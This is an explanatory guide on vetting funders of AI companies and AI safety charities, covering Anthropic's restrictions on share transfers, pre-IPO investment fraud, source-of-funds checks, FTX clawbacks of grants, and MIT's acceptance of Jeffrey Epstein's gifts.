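A company may not notice that a shareholder has agreed to sell shares through a forward contract. Suppose an early employee takes $1 million today and promises to hand over 10,000 shares once the company has gone public. Until then, the employee remains the registered owner, but the buyer gains or loses as the share price moves. If the shares carry votes, the buyer could also pay the employee to vote a particular way.

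### Anthropic's ban on unapproved sales

In a notice first published in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) told investors that any sale or transfer of its stock without board approval was void. The rule comes from its bylaws and covers preferred stock, common stock and "any interest" in either. After an unapproved sale, Anthropic wouldn't list the buyer in its books or recognise any shareholder rights. It also said it didn't allow special purpose vehicles (SPVs) to acquire its stock, and warned that forward contracts and tokens might be worthless.

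Investors had been using these routes for some time. In December 2024, the market data firm Notice (2024) told readers that Anthropic didn't allow direct transfers but that they could get indirect exposure through SPVs or forward contracts. Quartz reported that by May 2026, prices on secondary platforms implied that Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion, compared with $380 billion in its latest completed funding round.

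On May 12, Anthropic updated its notice to name eight firms that it said had no authority to trade its shares: Open Door Partners, Unicorns Exchange, Pachamama, Lionheart Ventures, Hiive, Forge Global, Sydecar and Upmarket. Forge objected, saying it never transfers private shares without the company's approval, and Hiive said the same. Sydecar described its role as administrative and said the organisers of each deal must confirm they have all the necessary consents. Unicorns Exchange said it only matches buyers with sellers, who must assess the deals themselves.

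Only some of these replies address Anthropic's complaint. Forge and Hiive say they follow the rule. Sydecar and Unicorns Exchange leave it to their users to get approval, so an unapproved deal could go through if a user lied. In a later version of its notice, Anthropic names only Unicorns Exchange, but adds that removing a firm from the list doesn't mean Anthropic approves of that firm's investment vehicles.

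The ban is strongest against someone who buys shares directly, because that buyer needs Anthropic to update its records. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* gives two reasons why it is weaker elsewhere. Some SPVs have contracts with approved shareholders instead of holding shares, and a company can hardly police those contracts. Under Delaware law, a restriction added after someone has acquired shares might not bind that person unless they agree to it. Axios also expected little enforcement, because lawsuits against many small holders could have delayed Anthropic's stock market listing.

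A company can make the ban more effective by asking every registered shareholder, at each new round, to certify that they haven't sold any interest in their shares. Some will lie, but others will disclose a contract they had thought harmless. The company should also introduce the ban at its first funding round, when it has few shareholders and all of them can agree to it.

### Fraud in shares before a listing

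Buyers who accept indirect stakes may not be able to tell whether any shares exist. *OpenAI, SpaceX investor funds went to strip clubs* (Gerut, 2026) describes two cases that the SEC announced on September 30, 2026. Owen Meyer and his firm, Meyer Global Management, had raised at least $18.5 million from nearly 100 investors, and the SEC accused them of misusing at least $1.27 million of it. Some of the money was for funds meant to hold OpenAI and SpaceX shares.

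In the other case, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Christopher Dinelli and Jacob Frankel of Beyond Alpha Ventures with defrauding 35 investors of more than $8.7 million. The SEC says their marketing listed SpaceX and the AI company xAI as holdings, although their funds never owned either. It also alleges that they raised nearly $6 million for shares in private companies but put less than half of it into those deals. One couple allegedly received a fake statement showing that their $750,000 had grown to $4.1 million.

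These are allegations, and *When pre-IPO shares are too good to be true* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that one of the Beyond Alpha partners called them "completely false", while the other partner and Meyer didn't respond to requests for comment. Authorities don't accuse any of the companies whose shares were on offer. Gerut adds that charges in other recent cases involved promises of access to Anthropic, among others.

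The investors bear most of the loss in such a fraud, but it matters to the AI company too, because a manager who would lie to clients about what they own could also lie to the company about who those clients are. Before approving an SPV, the company should ask for the subscription agreements and bank records that show who paid in, not just the manager's own list.

### Why a stock market listing ends most of this control

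A company can't approve each buyer of its shares once they're listed on an exchange, where buyers and sellers don't know each other and trades take a fraction of a second. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after the company and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). On the first day, 857 million shares changed hands, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That equals about three-quarters of the offering.

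Earlier owners will soon be able to sell freely too. Lock-up agreements stop most of them from selling for a time after the listing, but current and former staff, and directors and officers who aren't founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. About 1.3 billion more can be sold in four stages between December 15 and February 2. As the lock-ups end, shareholders who signed forward contracts can deliver the shares to buyers Anthropic never approved.

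Most people who own listed American shares hold them through a broker, so the company's own register doesn't show their names. US rules generally require public disclosure from anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed class of voting shares. Anthropic has about 7.73 billion Class A shares, so at the offer price of $83 an investor could own $32 billion worth of them before reaching that threshold. Large investment managers must report their holdings every quarter, but these reports don't include their clients' names. Sanctions still apply, although brokers and banks are now mainly responsible for screening buyers.

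Anthropic can still vet direct buyers, such as the seven strategic partners in its private sale. For shares sold on the exchange, it has to rely on limits on what shareholders can do. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so even someone who secretly bought every one couldn't outvote the founders.

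## Finding out where the money comes from

A company can know exactly who owns an investor and still not know whose money it is receiving, as happened to Anthropic with Bankman-Fried in 2021.

### How a rich investor can pay with someone else's money

Private banks have long dealt with this problem. The *Source of Wealth and Source of Funds FAQs* from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes source of wealth as the activities that produced most of a client's fortune, such as a business, a career or an inheritance. Source of funds covers the amount of a single payment, what generated the money, and the account holder, bank and country it comes from.

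The guidance gives the example of a client who grew rich from a salary, securities and property, and now wants to deposit the proceeds of a property sale. The land registry can confirm that he owned the property and that its price rose. A wire from his lawyer's account links the deposit to the sale. Without the wire, the bank would know only that he could have had the money. He might have spent the proceeds and borrowed the money for the deposit from a business partner.

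When the banks check a client's source of wealth, they look for a plausible story and don't try to account for every dollar. They accept some gaps in the history of an old family fortune if they can confirm its main milestones from sources independent of the client. An AI company can do the same with a one-page timeline of how the investor got rich. It should be stricter about the source of the funds being invested, because a single recent payment has a short trail that an honest investor can usually document in a few days.

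Four kinds of evidence help, and each leaves a different gap.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts of the entity that will pay | what the entity owned and owed on one date | what has happened since, and what the auditor missed |
| A confirmation the bank sends directly to the company's lawyers | the account exists and holds enough money | who else has a claim on that money |
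| The account name and number on the incoming wire | the agreed entity paid | how it got the money |
| Contracts and bank records for the sale, dividend or loan behind the payment | the payer owns the money, or borrowed it on known terms | whether the previous holder had the right to hand it over |

Suppose a holding company offers to invest $100 million. Its audited accounts show net assets of $30 million at the end of last year, and its bank confirms a balance of $120 million today. Both documents can be genuine, but unless the company has earned or raised $90 million since the end of last year, it must owe at least that much to someone. If the lender is an exchange that the holding company's founder also runs, the money may belong to the exchange's customers.

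The lawyers should trace the money back to an event that makes commercial sense and involves someone independent, such as the sale of a business to an unrelated buyer. For a venture fund, that event is usually a payment from its limited partners. The investment contract should name the paying account and let the company return money from any other account.

The Wolfsberg Group suggests that if the evidence falls short, a bank might refuse the client, restrict the account or monitor it more closely. Most of these options don't suit an AI company, which can't usefully monitor money it has already spent on chips. It can wait for better documents or refuse the investment.

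### Warning signs in a payment

One warning sign is a payment from an affiliate instead of the entity that signed the contract. Corporate groups often do this for tax or administrative reasons, but it can also hide who is really paying. FTX had customers wire deposits to North Dimension, an Alameda company whose name suggested no link to either firm. A recipient who saw that name on a wire and asked what the company did would have been close to discovering the problem. The Wolfsberg Group advises banks to establish and record how a third-party payer is connected to the client.

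An investor's wealth can also consist mostly of an asset they created. Suppose a founder issues a billion digital tokens, keeps 900 million and sells one million to the public at $10 each. At that price his holding is worth $9 billion, although buyers have paid only $10 million. If he tried to sell even a tenth of his tokens, the price would probably collapse. Unless a seller of AI shares accepts the tokens as payment, the founder has to borrow against them or find cash elsewhere. Much of Alameda's balance sheet consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had issued. A board should value such holdings at close to zero and ask what other assets the investor has.

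An unfamiliar auditor is a concern because the reliability of accounts depends on who checked them. When John Ray took over FTX, he told the court he wasn't familiar with Prager Metis, the firm that had audited its international exchange. In May 2026, Prager Metis agreed to pay almost $11.8 million to people who lost money at FTX, and the law firm Fenwick & West agreed to pay $54 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026). Small auditors can be competent, so the company's lawyers can check whether this one is licensed, whether it has other clients of similar size and complexity, and whether it will confirm directly that it signed the accounts.

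Boards should be particularly careful when the investor also runs an exchange, broker, bank or insurer, because the investor may be able to move customers' money easily. Having an independent custodian hold customers' assets makes this harder. If there isn't one, the AI company should ask for a recent independent reconciliation of customer deposits before it takes money from the investor's other companies.

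Unexplained haste is suspicious. In March 2022, Michael Giles, the founder of a stock-clearing firm called Embed, visited FTX's headquarters to discuss selling the firm. He told a colleague that FTX's US president had said they could write a cheque "tomorrow" if the two sides agreed on terms. Giles added that this was obviously a joke, but he thought they would move fast. According to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Alameda v Rocket Memorandum Opinion and Orders on Motions to Dismiss*, a month later the two sides had signed outline terms that valued Embed at $220 million and provided roughly $63 million in retention bonuses, including $55 million for Giles.

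Investors in a popular round have a commercial reason to hurry, since someone else may take their place. That reason is weaker when no one else is bidding, and an investor who then offers extra money to skip a bank confirmation is paying the company not to check where the money comes from.

### How a bankruptcy trustee can take the money back

When a funder goes bankrupt, a trustee or the managers running the bankruptcy can sue to claw back some of the payments the funder made before it failed. US law calls these payments fraudulent transfers, even though the recipient may have done nothing wrong. The main federal rule is section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, which govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* sets out in full. Under this rule, a court considers four questions.

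1. **Did the bankrupt funder's property leave its hands?** If a separate company that never went bankrupt made the payment from its own money, section 548 doesn't apply. But a court can look behind the name on the account, as it did with FTX's charity.
2. **Was the payment recent enough?** Section 548 reaches back two years from the bankruptcy filing. Trustees often use section 544(b) to bring claims under state law as well, as the textbook chapter *Fraudulent Transfers* explains, and Germain, in *Enhancing the Estate*, notes that the state period can be longer. In many states it is four years.
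3. **Was there actual or constructive fraud?** Actual fraud means that the funder intended to hinder, delay or defraud anyone it owed. Constructive fraud requires no bad intent. The trustee has to show that the funder received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was in financial trouble, for example because it was insolvent or the payment made it so.
4. **Does the recipient have a defence?** Under section 548(c), a recipient who took the money in good faith can keep it, but only up to the value it gave in return.

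FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, so the federal two-year period covered everything it had paid since November 11, 2020, including the money for its Anthropic shares. The trustee generally has two years after the filing to sue. Under a four-year state rule, a recipient could therefore face a lawsuit almost six years after receiving a payment.

A company that sold shares may also have a defence under section 546(e), which protects certain payments that involve financial institutions and securities contracts. Octus, a credit news service, reports that an appeals court used the section to block claims over withdrawals from funds that had invested with the fraudster Bernard Madoff, even though some recipients allegedly knew or had reason to know about the inflated values. But a startup would have to show that its payment falls within the rule, and the section doesn't stop a trustee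 from suing for actual fraud under section 548, which is the most likely claim when a funder has stolen the money.

### How ignored warnings can cost a recipient its defence

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, using new clients' money to pay invented profits to existing ones, until his arrest in December 2008. His trustee, Irving Picard, reported in *Trustee’s Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (2026) that he had recovered about $15.4 billion by March 2026. Picard's lawsuits have produced much of the modern law on good faith.

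One of them, *Irving H. Picard v. Saul B. Katz et al* from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, shows why the defence needs both value and good faith. Picard could recover profits unless the investors had given value for them, and their original investment unless they had acted in good faith. An investor has given value for a returned deposit, because the payment settles a debt, but not for an invented profit. The profits at issue came to $83.3 million.

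Courts disagreed about how much a recipient had to know before it lost the defence. In 2014 Judge Jed Rakoff set a high bar for Picard, requiring him to show that a recipient was wilfully blind, meaning it had deliberately avoided confirming a high probability of fraud. Rakoff thought a standard stricter on investors would be unfair, because they have no general duty to investigate their broker and often no practical way to do so.

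The Second Circuit rejected his view in *In Re Bernard L. Madoff Inv. SEC. LLC* (2021) and adopted a standard called inquiry notice, as six other federal appeals courts had already done. Under this standard, a court first asks what the recipient actually knew. It then asks whether those facts would have led a reasonable person in the same position to investigate, and whether a diligent investigation would have uncovered the fraud. The recipient also has to raise good faith as a defence, so the trustee doesn't have to disprove it in the complaint. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the decision revived about 90 lawsuits.

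The case against Citibank shows what kind of knowledge can matter. Citi had lent money to a fund that invested with Madoff, and the fund repaid it at least $343 million between 2005 and 2008. Picard alleges that Citi's own analysis found Madoff's returns statistically impossible for the strategy he described, and that Citi knew he had no independent custodian and couldn't confirm that his options trades existed. A Citi managing director concluded that "either the returns are not the returns or the strategy is not the strategy". When Citi met Madoff in November 2006, it allegedly asked only for basic corporate information and avoided raising its main suspicions.

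Citi protected itself by demanding that the fund compensate it for any fraud at Madoff's firm, and it turned down another deal that lacked this protection. Picard presents the demand as evidence that Citi suspected fraud. The appeals court didn't decide whether these allegations were true, but they should worry any board that responds to doubts about a funder only by negotiating safer terms. A trustee suing Anthropic would probably have asked what the company did about the red flags that led it to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares.

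A board that chooses not to investigate an investor takes a risk, even though the first question is what the recipient actually knew and the appeals court said that inquiry notice creates no general duty to investigate. A company can hardly avoid learning something about an investor who supplies most of a round, and once it knows something suspicious, doing nothing is the worst choice. A dated file of questions, answers and documents is good evidence of good faith, even if the funder lied convincingly. Even Temasek missed the fraud at FTX, so a small company that had asked sensible questions could argue that further investigation wouldn't have found it either.

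### A $500 million share sale and a $5 million grant

Suppose a trading firm pays an AI company $500 million for new shares and gives an AI safety charity $5 million. The firm is insolvent and uses stolen customer deposits for both payments. It goes bankrupt a year later, after the company has spent the investment on computing power and the charity has spent its grant on research.

| Situation | AI company repays | Charity repays |
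|---|---|---|
| Both acted in good faith, and the shares were worth $500 million | nothing | $5 million |
| Both acted in good faith, but the shares were worth only $350 million | $150 million | $5 million |
| Both ignored warnings that a diligent investigation would have confirmed | up to $500 million | $5 million |

In the first case, the trustee already holds shares worth what the firm paid for them and can sell them for the customers. Only their value when the company issued them matters, so a later fall in price doesn't create a debt. In the second case, the company's defence covers only the $350 million of value it gave. In the third, the company loses the defence, and the parties may also dispute what happens to the shares.

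The charity gave the trading firm nothing that the firm's creditors could sell, so neither good faith alone nor having spent the money protects it from having to repay the grant. The charity's researchers and the AI company's suppliers can normally keep what they were paid because they provided work, goods or services in return. If the charity passed part of the grant to another charity, the trustee may also pursue that charity but can't collect the same $5 million twice.

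The Bankruptcy Code's exception for charitable gifts protects only gifts by individuals, and only against claims of constructive fraud. It covers a gift of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, or more if the donor usually gives that much. A founder with an income of $40 million could give $5 million, or 12.5%, within the limit. The same gift from his company would not be protected, and a trustee who proved actual fraud could recover the gift in either case.

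No law sets how much a recipient must keep in reserve, so the amount has to depend on what the recipient found in its checks. If the AI company has good documents and independent investors paid the same price, money for legal costs is probably enough. If the funder paid far more than an independent valuation supports, the company should set aside the difference, which is $150 million in the second case. If there are serious unanswered questions about who owns the money, even the full $500 million is at risk, and a company that has to hold all of an investment in reserve gains little from accepting it.

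A charity's position is harder because the whole grant is at risk even when its checks find nothing wrong. It would have to replace whatever it has already spent with money from other sources. If it spends $1 million a year from a $5 million grant and the funder fails after 18 months, it still has $3.5 million and must find the other $1.5 million elsewhere. If the funder is well documented, the charity could reasonably keep $500,000 to $1 million of unrestricted money for lawyers and a first settlement payment. This wouldn't cover the full claim, but freezing the entire grant for up to six years would defeat its purpose. If the charity has found a red flag, it shouldn't spend any of the grant until it has resolved the problem.

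### What happened to FTX's grants

Bankman-Fried's companies and charitable fund gave money to many organisations in AI safety and effective altruism. After the bankruptcy, FTX's new managers asked for much of it back, and most of the larger recipients whose outcomes are public agreed to pay.

Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $26.8 million in donations from FTX, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. The charity's own investigation found no evidence that its trustees had known about the fraud at FTX. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academic research on risks such as AI, also returned all its FTX money in a settlement, according to its announcement, *BERI returns all FTX funds*.

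GiveWell, which recommends charities, received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary, the New Venture Fund, and passed it on to its top charities in May 2022. FTX's managers proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024, and in return the charities that had received the money no longer had to worry about a lawsuit. The payment came from GiveWell's unrestricted funds, so donors to those funds helped cover a debt that FTX had created.

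Small recipients further down the chain had some protection from being sued. In the court papers for the Effective Ventures settlement, FTX's lawyers said that suing many of the groups that had received smaller grants from the charity would not have been worth the cost, and that these groups might have additional defences, according to a discussion under *habryka's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

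Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, received about $4 million and had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed. By its own account, it offered to settle for a large part of its remaining assets and cash. FTX's managers rejected the offer, made no counteroffer, and sued. An organisation that is willing to pay can still face a long dispute, because neither side knows what a court would award or how much the organisation could pay without closing.

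Goodly Labs, an AI non-profit, chose to fight FTX's lawsuit over two grants. It had received $500,000 in March 2022 and $185,000 that October, 25 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. FTX sued on November 8, 2024, three days before the second anniversary of that filing. In the February 2026 *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware let the main claims go ahead.

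Goodly argued that the money had come from FTX Philanthropy, a separate non-profit that wasn't bankrupt. The FTX Recovery Trust, which is pursuing these claims for creditors, alleged that most of the non-profit's money had come from Alameda and was mixed with customer deposits. It also alleged that the money for each grant had reached the non-profit and gone on to Goodly the same day. Owens found these allegations enough, at this stage, to treat the money as FTX's property. A charity therefore can't assume that a donor's foundation shields it from the donor's creditors.

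She also accepted that the gifts could have been part of the fraud, because they improved Bankman-Fried's reputation, which could have helped him attract the money he needed to hide the losses. In the Embed case, by contrast, the same court had found that the complaint didn't explain how buying a company advanced the fraud. This distinction may help companies that sold shares to FTX, but it hurts charities, because almost any large public gift improves the donor's image.

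Owens dismissed a separate claim for unjust enrichment because the trust hadn't alleged that Goodly did anything wrong, but she let the clawback claims proceed. A judge must assume at this stage that the complaint is true, so her ruling doesn't decide whether Goodly has to pay. But it shows that an innocent charity can spend years in court over money it received and used as intended.

Most other recipients no longer face this risk because the trust's deadline for bringing new clawback suits passed in November 2024, as the forum post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains. The exceptions are recipients that FTX had already sued and those that had agreed in writing to extend the deadline. A demand letter alone didn't extend it.

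### The dispute over Ross Rheingans-Yoo's bonus

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former Jane Street trader, joined FTX to help with its charitable giving. FTX still owed him a bonus when it collapsed, and he wanted $650,000 of it to go to charity. In September 2025 the planned recipient was Manifold for Charity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025). The FTX trust objected, and he accused it of pursuing a "vendetta".

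On January 20, 2026, Judge Owens ruled that a former FTX employee could give his bonus to 1Day Sooner, a non-profit with ties to effective altruism. She said the FTX trust had no credible basis for opposing him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026). Sullivan's *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (2026) reports that the trust also faces sanctions and that the judge said its efforts had harmed everyone involved.

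Rheingans-Yoo was claiming, as a creditor, money FTX owed him for his work. Some reports, including Lever (2026), *FTX Trust To Appeal Loss On Ch. 11 Charity Claim Dispute*, call this a failed clawback, but the charity hadn't received a grant from FTX before the collapse. The ruling therefore gives little help to organisations such as Goodly, which received gifts and gave FTX nothing of value in return.

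The FTX trust appealed the ruling on Rheingans-Yoo's bonus claim to the federal district court in Delaware two days after it was issued, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). FTX had also sued him and several others in July 2023 to recover $71.6 million of investments and donations made through its charitable arm.

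## Checking a funder's conduct and governance

A board should sometimes refuse a funder even if he can prove that the money is his own. In 2008 the financier Jeffrey Epstein pleaded guilty in Florida to two sex offences, one involving a minor. Between 2012 and 2017 he gave $750,000 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), most of it to the Media Lab, a research centre whose staff have included AI researchers. MIT accepted the money although people at several levels of the institute knew about his conviction.

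A board therefore needs a way to find out what a funder has done and a rule for how to respond. Anthropic may have lacked a way to find out when it took Bankman-Fried's money, and MIT had no rule for how to respond.

### Court records and former colleagues

Public records are the cheapest place to start. US federal courts share one online search system, PACER, but state courts keep their own records. Epstein pleaded guilty in a state court, so a lawyer who searched only PACER would have missed the conviction. The search should cover everywhere the funder has lived or done business, and every company the lawyers found while tracing ownership. The SEC publishes its enforcement cases, and FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has a free database of their disciplinary records.

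Many civil lawsuits end in a confidential settlement, which leaves only the complaint and a dismissal in the public file. A complaint is one side's story, but it gives names and dates that the board can follow up. Three lawsuits from former partners over the same kind of conduct are more worrying than three unrelated disputes.

The board should find its own references through old press releases, court papers and lists of former directors. Good choices include the funder's former business partners and finance staff, and the founders of companies it backed that later failed. Most investors behave well while a company is growing, but the founder of a failed one can say whether the funder paid the instalments it had promised, and whether it tried to take the technology or the staff when the cash ran out.

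Specific questions work better than general ones. "Did he ever give investors a number you knew was wrong?" is harder to deflect with a polite answer than "Is he honest?" The caller should also ask how each person knows what they report. If three people heard a story from the same former partner, the board has only one account of it. Venture firms call about ten references before buying a small stake in a startup, and an AI company choosing its largest funder can call as many.

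### How strong is the evidence?

Boards can mistake gossip about a funder for proof, or dismiss solid evidence. It helps to agree beforehand on what each kind of evidence justifies.

| Evidence | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| Conviction or guilty plea | refusing outright if the crime involved fraud, theft, violence or abuse |
| Finding by a civil court or regulator | refusing if it concerns dishonesty, otherwise asking what has changed since |
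| Documented pattern, such as emails or repeated lawsuits over similar conduct | refusing unless the funder can explain it with documents |
| Several independent accounts | holding up the deal to look for documents, or refusing if other money is available |
| Single rumour | another call or two, but no decision |

An indictment or a complaint is only an allegation. Many American regulators settle cases without requiring the defendant to admit wrongdoing. Such a settlement is weaker evidence than a judgment but stronger than a complaint, because the funder agreed to a penalty. The 2018 warnings about Bankman-Fried would have justified a delay and a search for documents, but not yet refusing the money.

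A conviction can also understate what someone did, because a plea bargain covers only what the defendant agrees to admit. Epstein served 13 months, but by early 2013 his Wikipedia page reported that at least 40 girls had come forward with similar stories. He pointed to his light sentence as a sign of innocence, and at least one person who introduced him to scientists repeated this to investigators. Anyone weighing the conviction should also have read the police allegations.

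The board should normally let the funder respond before it makes a decision, unless there is a relevant conviction. When it asks for a response, it should leave out details that would identify a former employee who spoke in confidence.

### What MIT knew about Epstein

*Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) is the fullest account. It was written by three lawyers at Goodwin Procter, the firm MIT's governing board hired after the gifts became public. They drew on interviews with 59 witnesses and more than 610,000 emails and other documents, and counted ten gifts from Epstein totalling $850,000. The first was $100,000 in 2002 to support the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. After his conviction, Epstein gave $525,000 to the Media Lab and $225,000 for the work of Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering.

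| When | Who knew or learned what | What MIT did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | Lloyd knew about the conviction and didn't tell MIT | took $50,000 |
| November 2012 | fundraising researchers noted Epstein's record in the donor database | took another $50,000 in December |
| March 2013 | an employee sent Media Lab director Joi Ito a link to Epstein's Wikipedia page | took $100,000 in May |
| June 2013 | three vice presidents learned that Epstein was a convicted sex offender | kept the $100,000 and took $300,000 more by the end of 2014 |
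| January 2015 | the press reported new allegations, and one vice president had doubts | kept its approach and took $250,000 more by 2017 |
| February 2019 | Media Lab staff objected after a newspaper investigation | began returning a $25,000 transfer |

Epstein meant his 2012 gifts to MIT as a test. ProMarket's *The Epstein Report* notes that other universities were turning down his money. He told Lloyd he would send two payments "to see if the line jingles". Lloyd gave MIT's staff the name of Epstein's assistant instead of Epstein's. The assistant revealed the real donor a week later, but the employee handling the gift didn't know who Epstein was. When the researchers did find his record, they didn't tell anyone senior.

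Ito conducted what he called due diligence after meeting Epstein in February 2013. He searched the web and consulted influential people, including the Media Lab's co-founder, technology billionaires and a Harvard law professor. He told the investigators that Epstein's high-profile connections had vouched for Epstein's character. Meanwhile, a Media Lab employee who had read Epstein's Wikipedia page warned that Epstein "might not be an individual the Lab should work with", but Ito gave more weight to the opinions of the famous people.

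Calling well-known people in Epstein's circle was a poor way to check on him, because they had already accepted him. He built that circle by asking scientists he knew to introduce him to others they respected, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Professors in the Epstein files say they hoped friendship would lead to*. Someone with money at stake also shouldn't run the check, and Epstein had put $1 million into Ito's private investment fund and $250,000 into another of his ventures.

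Nobody verified Epstein's record as a donor either. Ito thought he had given Harvard more than $30 million, and an MIT vice president mentioned a $25 million centre. AM 590 The Answer reports that the actual total was a little over $9 million. In November 2013 Ito heard that Harvard had refused to let a professor take Epstein's money. Braceras and colleagues found no evidence that he told anyone at MIT about the refusal, although he and his staff had used Harvard's example to argue for accepting the gifts.

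### How anonymity hid the problem

In June 2013 Jeffrey Newton, MIT's vice president for fundraising, decided to return Epstein's $100,000, but Ito objected. Newton then agreed on a compromise with the general counsel, Gregory Morgan, and the treasurer, Israel Ruiz. MIT would keep the money and accept more, provided the gifts were small, unrestricted and anonymous.

MIT imposed anonymity on Epstein's gifts, although donors normally request it themselves. Nobody the lawyers interviewed could recall another such case. The administrators wanted to protect MIT's reputation and stop Epstein from using the university to repair his. But recording the gifts as anonymous also hid them from almost everyone inside MIT. When the chairman of MIT's governing board asked for Epstein's file in 2016, the adviser who checked the database found no giving history. The chairman later said that an institution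 may honour a donor's request for anonymity but shouldn't insist on secrecy.

The compromise failed on all three conditions. Epstein listed MIT on his websites and issued press releases claiming credit for two MIT projects he hadn't funded. MIT complained about the press releases but kept taking his money. By December 2014 Ruiz was willing to accept gifts of up to $10 million, a hundred times the gift that started the argument. $300,000 of the supposedly unrestricted money supported Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Epstein introduced to Ito. The Media Lab hired Bach largely because Epstein subsidised the cost.

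The vice presidents set no conditions on Epstein's access to campus. He visited at least nine times between 2013 and 2017 without their knowledge, sometimes with young female assistants, and staff found the visits disturbing. Morgan wrote in 2017 that they should assume everything would eventually become public. If they had assumed this in 2013, they would have had to ask whether they could defend the gifts in front of their own students.

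MIT had no rule on controversial donors. Its committees considered draft gift policies in 2012, 2013 and 2014, and senior leaders discussed another in 2018, but MIT adopted none. Braceras and colleagues therefore found no breach of policy, and concluded that three administrators had acted in good faith but made significant errors of judgment. A one-page rule could have listed the findings that disqualify a donor, taken the decision away from whoever wanted the money, and required a report to the governing board. When MIT's executive committee released the investigation's findings, it asked for a clear gift policy and a vetting process.

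The MIT Faculty Newsletter (2020) objected that the investigation wasn't independent because of who commissioned and paid for it. The objection matters most for the finding that MIT's president, Rafael Reif, didn't know about the gifts when MIT accepted them. In an August 2019 email, Reif wrote that he remembered conversations about them at senior meetings, but that his memory was probably faulty. The lawyers disclosed the email and explained why it didn't change their conclusion. Readers can disagree with them about Reif, but the sums and the emails among the vice presidents are hard to dispute.

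Epstein's gifts to MIT after his conviction mattered little to it financially. They add up to about an eighth of one percent of the more than $600 million in donations that MIT raised in its 2019 financial year alone.

### AI researchers in the released files

The US Department of Justice released about three million pages on Epstein on January 30, 2026. According to The Tech's *Epstein’s ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026), they include a 2014 trust that named MIT as a possible heir. The money would have created a "Jeffrey E. Epstein Fund" for students, although MIT had told Epstein a year before the trust to stay anonymous.

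The files also document contacts with AI researchers outside the Media Lab. In July 2016 Ben Goertzel thanked Epstein for his help in an exchange about sponsoring snacks and a reception at an AI conference (Goertzel (2016), in *quick question*). Epstein replied that "jeffrey epstein" was enough, which seems to answer a question about how to credit him. Even a small sponsorship can make a donor's name known to the people he wants to meet.

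Raw Story's *Unearthed Epstein emails contradict friends' claims they were unaware of crimes* reports that Epstein eventually paid Bach's $6,500 monthly rent, school tuition and travel. A researcher who receives personal payments like these can't easily object to anything the funder does, and his employer may not know about them.

In October 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), emailed Epstein an explanation of the institute's research and told him that its fundraiser had reached $257,000 of a $750,000 target (Yudkowsky, 2016, *What MIRI does, and why*). The next day he answered a follow-up question about the fundraiser's timing. The emails show that the two discussed MIRI's finances, but not that Epstein gave anything. MIRI has said that it decided against taking his money, which the emails neither confirm nor contradict.

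A name in the Epstein files isn't evidence of a relationship with him. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson never met Epstein, but his name appears 26 times, according to GBH's *Philanthropy is a significant form of power* (2026). An intermediary approached Aaronson in 2010 about funding a research project. He had never heard of Epstein, so he forwarded the message to his mother, who told him to be careful of "this slime machine". Her quick check accomplished more than MIT's fundraising office did two years later. Aaronson writes in *The time I didn’t meet Jeffrey Epstein* that he gets funding offers about every month and most go nowhere, so he had little reason to think about the 2010 offer again.

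### Why the legal minimum isn't enough

American securities law has its own test of a shareholder's past, but Epstein's conviction wouldn't have failed it. Private companies usually sell shares under Rule 506, which spares them from registering the sale with the SEC. Rule 506(d), the "bad actor" rule, takes this exemption away if certain people connected with the company have a disqualifying event on their record. The SEC's *Disqualification of Felons and Other "Bad Actors" from Rule 506 Offerings* (2013) is a guide for small companies. The events are mostly financial:

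- convictions within the past ten years connected with selling securities, false SEC filings or work as a broker or investment adviser (five years for the company itself)
- court orders from the past five years that still forbid someone from such conduct
- final orders by state financial regulators and some federal ones that bar someone from the industry, or that rest on fraud within the past ten years
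- certain SEC disciplinary orders, and suspension or expulsion from a body such as FINRA

Mondaq's *Bad Actors Snubbed at Golden Globes but Awarded Guidance from SEC* explains that an SEC order to stop breaking anti-fraud rules is a disqualifying event only if the violation involved intent or recklessness, which lawyers call scienter. A company can keep its exemption if it took reasonable care and still couldn't have known about the event. It can also ask the SEC for a waiver.

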